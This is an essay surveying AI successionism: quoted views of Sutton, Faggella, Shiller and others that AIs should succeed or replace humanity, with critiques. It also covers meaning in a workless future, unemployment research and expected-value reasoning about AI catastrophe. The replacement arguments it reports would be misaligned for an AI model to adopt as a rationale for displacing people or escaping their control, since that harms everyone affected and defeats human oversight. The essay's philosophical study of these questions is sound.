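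Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding good results), also compares AIs to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. In 2023 he said that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He told the magazine that human understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans". Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton could accept the end of humanity if people really were holding the universe back.

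Comparing AI to children leaves out a lot. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but not that their children have a right to kill them, and the law restrains grown children who try.

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a more careful argument in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. As Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, sets it out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If people can make the world significantly better for future generations at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so.
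2. People will plausibly be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose.
3. Such beings could have better lives than humans do.
4. People should therefore bring about their own extinction, so that the planet's resources can go to these beings.

Many people already accept something like the first premise when they argue for cutting carbon emissions, but they usually take "future generations" to mean human ones. Shiller's argument works only if the phrase covers any beings who might live later and if human extinction counts as a small loss.

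Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks what kind of AI would deserve to take over. In September 2025 he ran an invitation-only symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humans may not be its best carriers, and that AI might spread it further and have kinds of experience that people cannot imagine. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes Faggella to be arguing for a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

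The word "worthy" matters because most possible AIs might not qualify. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes an unworthy AI that turns everything into paperclips, makes no art, takes no interest in philosophy, and does only the science that helps it make more paperclips. Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible, seems to have no test of worthiness. Samuel reports that its founder, Guillaume Verdon, speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, but Alexander's paperclip maker would also be very intelligent.

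It is hard to say how many people hold these views. Samuel says successionism is not a fringe view and notes that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to the symposium. But the guests at an event about successors are not a fair sample of the industry, and some hoped to keep humanity going in an altered form. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström calls successionism a minority view. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a small group of AI builders with "successionist-lite" views, who don't mind whether AIs or people run things, or would prefer AIs. Even a small group could matter, because few people can build the most advanced systems.

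*The Memetics of AI Successionism* predicts that the idea of AI replacing humanity will gain supporters because the risks of AI are painful to think about. A person who comes to see replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable no longer has to worry about it. This might explain why the view is popular, but it isn't evidence that the view is false, since people also find it comforting to believe that humanity is irreplaceable.

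### Replaced by machines or turned into them

Samuel's article and an essay by Häggström helped to spread the term "AI successionism". In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the term covers only one of two routes to the end of the human species. On the first route, people build independent AIs that displace them. On the second, people turn themselves into something else by radically enhancing their bodies or by copying their minds into computers, known as uploading. Supporters of the second route often strongly oppose the first.

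Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew a similar contrast in a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. He wrote that people could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or they could work out how to merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software.) In an October 2026 post quoted in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a biological bootloader.

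Transformation sounds better than replacement because people seem to survive it, but philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether someone could survive a change like uploading. Suppose a machine scans a dying woman's brain and runs an exact copy of her mind after her death. She has survived if all that matters is that her memories and character continue, but if her survival depends on her living brain, she has died and the copy only remembers being her. If uploading kills people, then uploads would be replacements for humans, even though they would remember human lives.

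People who hope that humanity will spread across the galaxy face another difficulty. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* points out that human bodies need oxygen, water and food, and that people can think only so deeply. The beings who enjoyed such a future might therefore be "us" only in a loose sense.

Torres also distinguishes between creating a new species and letting it take humanity's place. Someone could want ordinary humans and posthumans (the beings that transformed people would become) to live side by side. Torres thinks coexistence is totally implausible, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources. This is the argument that people keep their influence only while others need them, applied to survival. But people spend money on elderly relatives and nature reserves without getting any work in return, so being useless does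 not guarantee extinction, though it would leave ordinary humans dependent on goodwill.

Torres also describes supporters of transformation as favouring extinction. This seems unfair to some of them. Torres grants that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never publicly call for the human species to die out, and infers the danger from what a world run by posthumans would be like. People who back a risky plan may be reckless about its outcome without wanting it.

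### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for siding with humans against digital minds. The word implies that preferring one's own species is like racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already answered this charge in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. Williams pointed out that racists seldom give race alone as a reason. They say that members of other races are stupid or dangerous, which is false. But people openly treat "she's a human being" as a reason to rescue a stranger, and they need no false belief to support it.

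Williams thought that nothing, including humanity, is important to the universe, so there is no cosmic ranking in which people could turn out to be worth less than something else. In one of his examples, wise and well-meaning aliens take over the Earth and conclude, after fair consideration, that it would be better without people. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning convincing and help them. Williams thought the question to ask such people was which side they were on. Samuel makes a related point about successionists, who say that AI could be more valuable without saying to whom.

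The successionist can answer that a racist might also ask "which side are you on?" Suppose an AI could love, hope and suffer exactly as a person does. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that it would deserve moral consideration similar to a human being's, and that its makers would probably owe it more than they owe a stranger. This is a strong reason not to abuse such an AI. Williams's view is compatible with this, since a mother can save her own child first without thinking she may harm other people's children.

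But duties to existing AIs do not create a duty to bring more into existence, because an AI that is never built is not deprived of a life. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, goes further and argues that people are obliged not to create AIs whose interests would exceed their own in quality or quantity. Shiller's argument depends on the opposite view, that the chance to create better lives is a strong reason to create them, even if this ends the human line.

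Other successionists accept partiality but extend it to machines. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that it was fine if humans did not survive, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. But a library also preserves human writing without replacing its readers, so this argument would be more convincing if the AI also cared about the things people care about.

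### What the last human generation would lose

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) how people would live if they knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. In one thought experiment, a person will live to old age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. In another, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but no more babies are born. Scheffler expected many people to lose interest in long projects such as cancer research, and perhaps in art and scholarship. If so, much of what people value in their own lives depends on people they will never meet living after them.

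This creates a problem for Shiller's first premise. The gentlest way to replace humanity would be for people to stop having children, which is the situation in James's novel with AIs added. If Scheffler is right, the last generations would lose a great deal even though nobody harmed them physically.

A successionist can reply that Scheffler's argument doesn't apply if AIs outlive us and continue our projects. A mathematician might be happy for an AI to finish her proof, and a composer might not mind who listened as long as somebody did, so the argument is weaker for projects like these. It keeps its full strength for work on human illness, for family traditions, and for languages and religions that people practise together. The argument also relies on a plausible guess about how people would react, but Sutton's equanimity suggests that not everybody would react the same way.

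### The claims of people now alive

Sutton's comparison with children fits a peaceful handover, but he has also asked an audience to consider the case where everything fails and AIs kill everyone. The usual objection is that people have a claim not to be killed, and benefits to others do not cancel it. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs.

Successionists can avoid this objection by proposing that people stop having children, so that nobody dies early. But even a small community that kept having children could keep humanity alive, so a voluntary end would require nearly every couple on Earth to agree. If some refused, successionists would have to either force them or accept that humans and AIs would coexist.

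Nobody has shown that people would agree to be replaced. Torres thinks that all but a tiny share of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by AI. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. Häggström thinks that solving the technical problem of making AI share human values would not be enough to entitle companies to go ahead with superintelligence. They would also have to respect democracy and everyone's right not to have their life suddenly uprooted without their consent.

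Successionists answer that people often make enormous changes without asking everyone. Nobody held a vote on the industrial revolution, and future generations can never consent in advance. Majorities have also been badly wrong. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries, and abolitionists were right to oppose it before most people agreed.

The comparison with slavery does not help much, because abolition gave enslaved people control over their own lives, while replacement would take that control away from everyone. The industrial revolution is a better precedent, but people who disliked its results could still pass factory laws or join unions. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that Page and Sutton wanted to play "dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime.

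### Whether the successors would feel anything

If AIs have no experiences, nobody would be carrying the torch in Faggella's image, however much the machines built. Sutton's hope that consciousness will continue without humans would not come true either. Alexander admits that consciousness is a fuzzy idea but still wants people like Page to take it into account.

Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness. In animals they can look for brains and reactions to injury like ours, but an AI's hardware is very different from a brain. An AI's own reports aren't much use either, because a language model learns from billions of sentences in which people describe their feelings and could produce convincing descriptions of pain whether or not it felt any.

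*AI Successors Worth Creating?* is a commentary on an article by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who propose artificial successors as insurance. They want humanity to survive and would rely on robots only if a disaster, such as an incurable virus, was about to end it. Doubt about whether the successors would be conscious is a weaker objection to this proposal. If humanity is going to die out anyway, creating successors that may feel nothing would do little harm and might preserve something. The commentary raises the worry that planning for successors could make people too quick to accept extinction as inevitable.

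Successionists who want to replace a thriving humanity need a stronger answer. They could promise to create only conscious AIs, but then they would have to know what makes an AI conscious. They could value intelligence or complexity whether or not anybody experiences it, as Verdon's remarks suggest he does, but few people would think a universe of brilliant machines that felt nothing was better than this one. Their best answer is that even a small chance that AIs are conscious may suffice if there are enough of them.

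### Eight billion people or eighty billion AIs

Suppose that the world's resources can support either 8 billion people or 80 billion AIs. If the AIs are conscious, each has a life exactly as good as a person's. If they are not, their lives have no value to anyone. On the view that only total welfare counts, people should choose the option with the higher expected total. Replacement breaks even when

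p × 80 billion = 8 billion

where p is the probability that the AIs are conscious. So p is 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 20% would have to favour replacement, and with 8 trillion AIs the break-even point would fall to 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs' lives would be good. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are conscious and happy, and a 10% chance that they are conscious and as miserable as people are happy. The expected total is 16 billion good lives minus 8 billion bad ones, a net of 8 billion, which only just matches humanity.

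It also matters whether people and AIs could share the world. If people used only part of its resources, the AIs could have the rest.

| Share of resources that people use | AIs that could live alongside them | Chance of consciousness at which replacement breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 10% |
| Half | 40 billion | 20% |
| A tenth | 72 billion | 100% |

In the last row, removing 8 billion people makes room for only 8 billion more AIs, so doing so could never increase the expected total. A successionist might reply that AIs could use resources far more efficiently. If the resources that support one person could support a thousand happy AIs, replacement would break even at 0.1%, however large the rest of the universe was.

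In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce, so they could conclude that enough happy AIs would justify that risk. But they could also reject the risk if they think that AIs are unlikely to be conscious or happy, or that an AI powerful enough to replace humanity would probably fill the universe with something worthless.

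Most objections to successionism are to its method of adding up welfare, rather than to its estimates of the total. Williams denies that people have to add up welfare from a standpoint that belongs to nobody. People who object to killing deny that a new AI life can make up for a person's death, so they reject the assumption that only the total matters. People who demand consent reject it too, because they think it also matters how a change comes about.

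Including Scheffler's point in the calculation would barely change the result. Suppose replacement made the last human generation's lives a quarter less valuable, which is equivalent to losing 2 billion good lives. If there would be 80 billion human lives over the next ten generations without replacement, and 800 billion AI lives with it, the break-even point would rise only from 10% to 10.25%. But people who find Scheffler's argument powerful probably think that the last generation could refuse such a sacrifice, however many AIs would benefit.

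Doubt about consciousness mostly changes p, not the method of comparing expected totals. But some people would reject the gamble itself. At the break-even point, there is a 90% chance that replacement ends human experience and puts no other experience in its place. Someone can reasonably refuse that bet even though the expected totals are equal, just as she might refuse to stake her house on a fair bet.

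### Who may decide

Even if we accept every premise, it does not follow that an AI company has the right to replace humanity. Judging which outcome is best does not give someone authority over everybody else. A man might be right that the family next door would be happier in another city, but he has no right to move them there.

This is especially important because estimates of p differ so much. Someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% reach opposite conclusions from the same calculation, and no experiment can yet show which is closer to the truth. If any company could act on its own estimate, the most confident one would decide for everybody. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that their AI is a worthy successor. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one company makes this mistake is about 40%. Philosophers call this problem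 the unilateralist's curse. Even a committed successionist therefore has a reason to want rules that no single company can bypass, since an unworthy successor could prevent a worthy one from existing.

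## Whether life can go well when nobody's effort is needed

Even if nothing replaces humanity, the purpose claim could come true, and people could end up with nothing useful to do. Philosophers who discuss this possibility usually assume that everything else has gone well: people are safe and rich, and machines do what people want. They ask whether such a life would be worth living.

### From losing jobs to losing hobbies

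In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls a world that no longer needs human effort "post-instrumental". Under shallow redundancy, machines do every job better and more cheaply than people, except perhaps a few jobs where customers want somebody conscious. A former accountant can still go running, learn Italian and bring up her daughter, and these activities do as much good as they ever did. Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a fairly superficial problem, which a society could solve by teaching people to use their leisure well. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, finds this part persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical examples of a leisure culture.

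Under deep redundancy, the accountant's hobbies lose their purpose too. She runs to stay fit, but tiny robots could keep her fit while she sleeps. She could have Italian edited into her brain overnight. An AI that knew her taste would shop for her better than she could herself. Arena Magazine describes the most disturbing of Bostrom's examples, an AI nanny that is "flawed in all the right ways" and would raise her daughter better than she could.

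The example of raising children is less convincing than the one about exercise. A runner who only wants to be fit loses nothing if she gets fit some other way, but a child who wants her mother will not be satisfied with somebody more skilful. The mother also wants to bring up her daughter herself, not just to know that she is brought up well. Still, if an AI nanny were much better, a mother who refused all its help would be putting her own wishes first. Bostrom adds that raising children could not give purpose to a whole life that lasted many centuries.

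### What Bostrom thinks would be left

People in Bostrom's utopia could feel intense pleasure whenever they liked and alter their minds so that they never felt bored, but their lives might still be boring. Chace retells Bostrom's example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a character called Peer rewires his brain to delight in carving chair legs and makes hundreds of thousands of them.

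Bostrom suggests that people who want more than pleasant feelings could turn to art and the beauty of scientific truths that machines have already discovered. Smaller pleasures might stay enjoyable even longer, since a cup of tea on someone's 200th birthday can be as good as one a century earlier. Those who miss effort could play sports or take on challenges that an AI designs for them, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose".

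Making a difference to somebody else is harder to arrange. In one scheme, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* finds a little gimmicky, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb does some good. As a last resort, Bostrom turns to things that nobody can delegate. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for a believer, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfill her hope that they will remember her.

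According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which would rule out most lives in this utopia. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that wonderful experiences could make up for a lack of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. This is a serious gap, because two people could agree about everything that would happen in utopia and still disagree about whether its pleasures were worth the loss of purpose.

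### A life of games

The philosopher John Danaher (2019) is more enthusiastic. He writes in *Automation and Utopia* that "human obsolescence is imminent" and that people should treat it as an opportunity. He argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, including many who enjoy it. Taking a job makes sense for each person, but the combined result is a labour market where employers have arbitrary power, jobs become less secure and work takes over people's free time.

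A machine that could take over the bad jobs would probably also take over science and the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives their meaning. People could try to keep up by merging with machines, but Danaher thinks this is uncertain and might draw them back into work (*In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, 2019). He would rather people left useful activity to the machines and devoted themselves to family, friends and games.

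The idea comes from Bernard Suits's dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers don't wish they could use their hands, and a mountaineer would refuse a helicopter ride (New Statesman, 2019). They accept an inefficient method because the activity would not exist without it. In Suits's utopia, where machines supply everything, even building a house by hand is a game.

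Danaher adds that success in a game must serve no higher purpose, though the skills and friendships that come from playing are real. Two of Danaher's arguments for such a life are that craftspeople do better work when they don't have to sell it, and that people who don't depend on a wage are freer to live as they choose. The argument about craft is only half right. Commercial pressure can spoil a carpenter's work, but a customer who complains about a wobbly table also helps keep the standard up.

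Critics object that leaving the pursuit of knowledge and the relief of suffering to machines would make people's lives poorer. Danaher replies that people may have a duty to let machines take over, just as it is wrong to insist on driving if self-driving cars are safer. This argument holds for activities in which human mistakes hurt others, but not for an amateur repeating a machine's scientific discovery, which endangers nobody.

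It is also unclear which games could keep people interested for so long. On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher discusses Christopher Yorke's objection that nobody can describe such games. Yorke expects even chess to bore people who have endless time to study it. Danaher answers that they could move on to another game, and that a game machines have solved might still be too hard for humans to solve. Sport may have a different problem. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical computer that uses a weightlifter's genes and training to predict exactly how much she will lift, which would leave little reason to hold the contest.

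Suits had doubts too. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes the end of the dialogue, where the inhabitants of utopia start to feel that their lives are "scarcely worth living" if they are merely games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers, and then ban the computers. Eventually everyone believes carpentry is a vital task again. Mitchell finds the passage ambiguous, but one natural reading is that people would rather deceive themselves than live without being needed.

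### Being useful and being wanted

A volunteer lifeboat crew and a rowing club both train in bad weather and get better with practice. If drones became much better than the crew at rescuing people, the crew could carry on as a rowing club. They would keep the difficulty, the skill and the friendships, but nobody in the water would depend on them. A volunteer who joined for the challenge would lose very little, but one who joined because her brother had drowned would lose her main reason for being there, and making the rowing harder would not restore it.

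Games and other shared activities create some needs of their own. A football team needs its goalkeeper to turn up, and a choir with only one bass needs him at rehearsals. These needs are real, although they exist only because people chose to play or sing. They are less convincing when someone invents them just to give another person a purpose. In Bostrom's example, the climber knows that her friend could have spared her the trouble by not making the pledge.

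People also want one another for reasons that have little to do with performance. A widower who looks forward to his daughter's call on Sunday would not accept a more entertaining caller in her place. A machine can't outperform her at being his daughter as it can outperform an accountant at accounting. Human effort would therefore keep some practical purpose even in Bostrom's utopia, as long as people kept wanting each other's company. AI companions could weaken that wish by being easier to get along with.

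The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to measuring people by their tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that such definitions reduce human intelligence to what markets will pay for. By such a definition, a machine counts as superhuman if it produces more than a person does, even if it has no empathy and cannot reflect on itself.

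Vallor also states that AI has no inner experience, which nobody can yet prove, and compares people with the much weaker systems of 2024. But the main objection doesn't depend on either point. A newborn baby performs no useful tasks, and nobody thinks she matters less than software that does. Restrepo's conclusion that workers "would not be missed" is about output, not about whether their friends would miss them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people lose their worth when machines outperform them, but it may not comfort a nurse who already knows that she matters and wants to be useful.

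### People who lost their work

The classic study of a community without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. *The Marienthal Study*, from the Archive for the History of Sociology in Austria, reports that unemployment affected about three-quarters of the village's families. Researchers from Vienna studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932. They collected records on 478 families and had 80 people fill in time sheets (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

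People had far more free time and did less with it. In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found that subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, although the unemployed could get it very cheaply. Subscriptions to a lighter paper that cost more than twice as much fell by only 27%. The athletic club lost 52% of its members between 1927 and 1931, despite cutting its fees for the unemployed to almost nothing. Of 100 men, 88 no longer carried a watch, according to a later summary by Oeser.

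Jahoda and colleagues classed 23% of families as unbroken, 70% as resigned and 7% as broken. Resigned families kept their homes tidy and looked after their children but made no plans. In one unbroken family, the father had lost his job but people still needed him. He held a political post, and neighbours kept coming to him for advice. One family is very little evidence, though, and he may have kept the post because he was unusually energetic.

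Marienthal is a poor guide to a rich society without work. Its families had barely enough to live on, and anyone caught doing casual work could lose their unemployment relief, which discouraged people from making themselves useful. Some of the most energetic villagers had probably left before the researchers arrived. Lazarsfeld later admitted that the sampling was probably never very good and that the team had developed its categories by intuition. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, adds that admirers of the study have largely overlooked its political origins.

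Later research separates the effects of losing work and losing income. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) used yearly surveys of the same German men to compare each man's life satisfaction in and out of work. Unemployment reduced it by much more than the lost income could explain. Loss of status probably explains some of the rest. Andrew Clark (2003) used a similar British survey and found that unemployment hurt people less if their partner or many others in their region were also out of work.

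Retirement is another test, because society doesn't expect retired people to have a job. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their days can hardly have changed. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied afterwards as before.

These results suggest that people might cope much better without work if nobody expected them to work. But pensioners can look back on a working life, and many still look after grandchildren or volunteer. Their experience shows that people can live with something like shallow redundancy, but not that they can live with deep redundancy. In Marienthal, people became resigned even with so many neighbours in the same position, but poverty may explain that.

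### Giving people a job or the same money

An experiment can separate the effects of work from those of income more cleanly. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (*The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, 2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees may not legally take formal jobs. They randomly offered some people two months of paid part-time work recording their neighbours' activities. Others received the same amount of money without the job, and a control group received only a small fee for answering surveys.

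On an index that combined depression, stress, self-worth and similar measures, workers scored 0.21 units higher than the control group. People who received only the money scored 0.06 higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. After eight weeks, about two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

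The job seems to have helped mainly by making people feel more valuable to their families. The others brought home just as much money without earning it, so earning it apparently mattered. There was little sign that the social side of the work or its benefit to the community made the difference. Because the researchers created the job for the experiment, the result also offers some support for Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose.

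But only 11% of these refugees had worked in the previous month, so the job may have raised their standing because it was rare. If everyone had an invented job, it would not set anyone apart. The refugees had also lost their homes and had very little to do. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the results to other settings. Two months is also too short to tell whether people would eventually tire of work that a machine could do better.

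Cash alone has had limited effects in the United States too. In one trial, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments improved recipients' mental health in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second. These recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than the control group. Danaher cites earlier basic income experiments as evidence that people don't become idle when they have a guaranteed income. That is reassuring about modest, temporary payments, but most people in such trials expect to need a job again, so the trials can't show what people would do if their work were never needed again.

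### Chess after the machines

Chess is the best example of an activity that people kept up after machines surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about a decade the best players had no realistic chance against the best programs. The game has flourished since. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, though many of them rarely play. Players train with programs far stronger than they are, but tournaments ban those programs during games. We would expect this from Suits's definition, since a player who lets a computer choose her moves avoids the obstacle she came to overcome.

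Chess also counts against Yorke's worry about boredom, at least so far. Programs have worked out an enormous amount about the game, but no human can remember enough of it to make playing pointless. However, chess was already a game, so machines took away very little that other people depended on. Most players also have jobs or families that need them, so the survival of chess as a pastime doesn't show that pastimes alone can fill a life.

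Some players of the board game Go did lose something when AI surpassed them. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, lost a match to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He explained that even if he became the best human player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Most Go players never expected to be the best in the world, so they had less to lose.

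## How far to be optimistic or pessimistic about technology

Two people can agree about everything AI is likely to do and still disagree about whether to be optimistic. They may differ on whether optimism means expecting the future to be better than today or just expecting it to be good, and on whether to focus on the most likely outcome or the worst one.

### What techno-optimism means

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), Danaher defines techno-optimism as the stance that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Techno-pessimism is the opposite stance. A stance is a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person commits to over time, so a passing good mood doesn't count. Improvement alone doesn't justify optimism either. If the world were dreadful and everyone got an extra ice cream each week, Danaher would see no reason for optimism.

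In its strongest form, techno-optimism is the view that technology alone is certain to make good prevail over bad by a wide margin. In its weakest form, it is the view that technology, as one important cause among several, could make good prevail by a small margin. People can also feel differently about the present and the future. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, are often gloomy about a world in which people age and die but very hopeful about the future.

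A techno-optimist has to defend four premises:

- facts: what the world is like, or probably will be like;
- values: which standards decide whether that is good;
- evaluation: by those standards, good probably prevails over bad;
- technology: technology probably plays a key role in this.

People who agree on the facts may still disagree because their values differ. Someone who cares most about health and free time would approve of the imaginary country that lives on machine income, but someone who cares most about being useful might not. Better data on jobs and wages would not settle their disagreement.

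### Five objections to optimism

The first of five common objections Danaher considers is this disagreement about values. Optimists can reply that life is improving by so many standards that the critic's own is probably among them. Danaher calls this "pluralistic overwhelm" and gives Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) as an example. The reply works less well against the fear of relative disempowerment, because life could improve in many ways while the one loss that worries the critic still occurs.

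According to the treadmill objection, people get used to each improvement and soon want more, so they never end up satisfied. Danaher answers that this applies to satisfaction but not to everything people value. A child who survives an illness is better off even if her parents come to take her survival for granted.

The unsustainability objection is that growth uses up finite resources. Optimists point out that technology can do more with less. An aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and only 12.75 grams by 2011. But total aluminium use would still rise if people bought more than about seven times as many cans. Another version of the objection is that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. That limits how long anything good can last, but it has little bearing on what to do about AI this century.

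Danaher largely accepts the insufficiency objection, that technology alone cannot make the world good because people can use it for harm. Societies also need ways of choosing which ideas to develop, such as markets, elections, scientific review and law, but none of these specifically selects what is best for people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that markets and governments would choose what is best for people even less reliably if they no longer depended on human work.

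Danaher takes most seriously the objection that optimism about technology is irrational. Nobody can predict technology far ahead, because progress comes in bursts and often depends on luck, so confident optimism can resemble religious faith. He replies that the same ignorance undermines confident pessimism, and defends a modest optimism based on human agency. He argues that technology could help good to prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. People are more likely to try if they believe they can succeed, so they should cultivate that belief and act on it.

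This is a reasonable view for people who still have influence. If they had lost it, their belief in collective action, however firm, would change nothing. Danaher's optimism would therefore become harder to justify as people handed over more decisions, even if their lives were getting more comfortable.

### How a small risk can outweigh a likely benefit

The philosopher Peter Königs objects that Danaher's definition doesn't fit the decision people face. Someone who believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has never wondered whether good outweighs bad overall. A government deciding whether to allow a technology also needs to know whether it would improve the world, not whether the world would then be good.

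Königs defines optimism about a technology by how good or bad its possible outcomes are and how probable each one is. An optimist thinks this combination is favourable enough to prefer the technology to the status quo, while a pessimist thinks the combination is unfavourable.

By this definition, a person can expect a good outcome and still be a pessimist. Königs imagines a technology with about an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of causing human extinction. Calling this grounds for optimism because things would probably turn out well would seem like a cynical joke. Some of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues might therefore count as pessimists, even though they thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

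A simple calculation shows what such a judgement involves. Give the status quo a score of 0, the benefit +1 and the catastrophe −9. If p is the probability of catastrophe, and the benefit happens otherwise, then

expected value = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p

The technology breaks even when the risk, p, is 10%. Its expected value is +0.5 at a risk of 5%, −0.5 at 15%, and −1.0 at 20%.

Now suppose the technology will arrive anyway, but a delay would cut the risk from 20% to 15%. The lower risk raises the expected value by 0.5, so the delay is worthwhile if it loses less than 0.5, or half the benefit. If people could refuse the technology, they should still refuse it at 15%, because its expected value would be −0.5, and refusing it would give them 0. If the delay cut the risk to 5%, they would have a reason to accept the technology, as long as the loss from the delay was less than 0.5.

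The score of −9 is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Score for catastrophe | Break-even risk | Expected value at 20% risk | Delay from 20% to 15% is worth any cost below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | +0.6 | 0.1 |
| −4 | 20% | 0 | 0.25 |
| −9 | 10% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| −99 | 1% | −19 | 5 |
| −999 | 0.1% | −199 | 50 |

A reasonable score depends on what someone means by humanity becoming redundant. Someone who imagines comfortable citizens with less political influence might choose −1 and accept a 20% risk, while someone who imagines extinction might choose −999 and reject a 1% risk. They could argue about probabilities without noticing that they have different catastrophes in mind. A successionist might not give extinction a negative score.

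Very low scores also cause problems. At a score of −999,999, the break-even risk is one in a million, so almost any measure against the danger seems worthwhile, including a worldwide police state. The AI researcher Richard Ngo takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, but warns that people have often used such calculations about humanity's future to justify totalitarianism. One answer is to include the harm of a police state in the calculation, since a tyranny that nobody could overthrow would also be a catastrophe.

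### What people gain by waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a technology safer, provided people learn how dangerous it is. With the same score of −9, suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. The average is 8%, which is below the break-even point, so going ahead at once has an expected value of +0.2. If people find out the true risk first, they can go ahead at 1%, for an expected value of 0.9, or refuse at 15%, for a value of 0, which averages 0.45. Finding out first is therefore worth 0.25, minus any loss from the delay.

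This gain depends on the catastrophe being irreversible. If people could easily undo the damage, they could introduce the technology, see what happened and withdraw it if necessary. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument about building on wild land that nobody could later restore. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value".

Gradual disempowerment would remove humanity's options bit by bit, rather than all at once as extinction would, so it would be much harder to recognise the last moment at which waiting would still help.

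Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime and can act on it. A pause would achieve little if nobody studied AI safety during it, or if a competitor released the technology anyway. Some dangers also become visible only in working systems, so a complete halt could stop the research that would reveal them.

Delay can do irreversible harm too, because someone who dies this year cannot benefit from next year's cure. If catastrophe is valued at −9, removing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.1. A year's delay that does 0.02 of harm is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points, leaving aside anything people might learn.

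### Speed up, slow down or change direction

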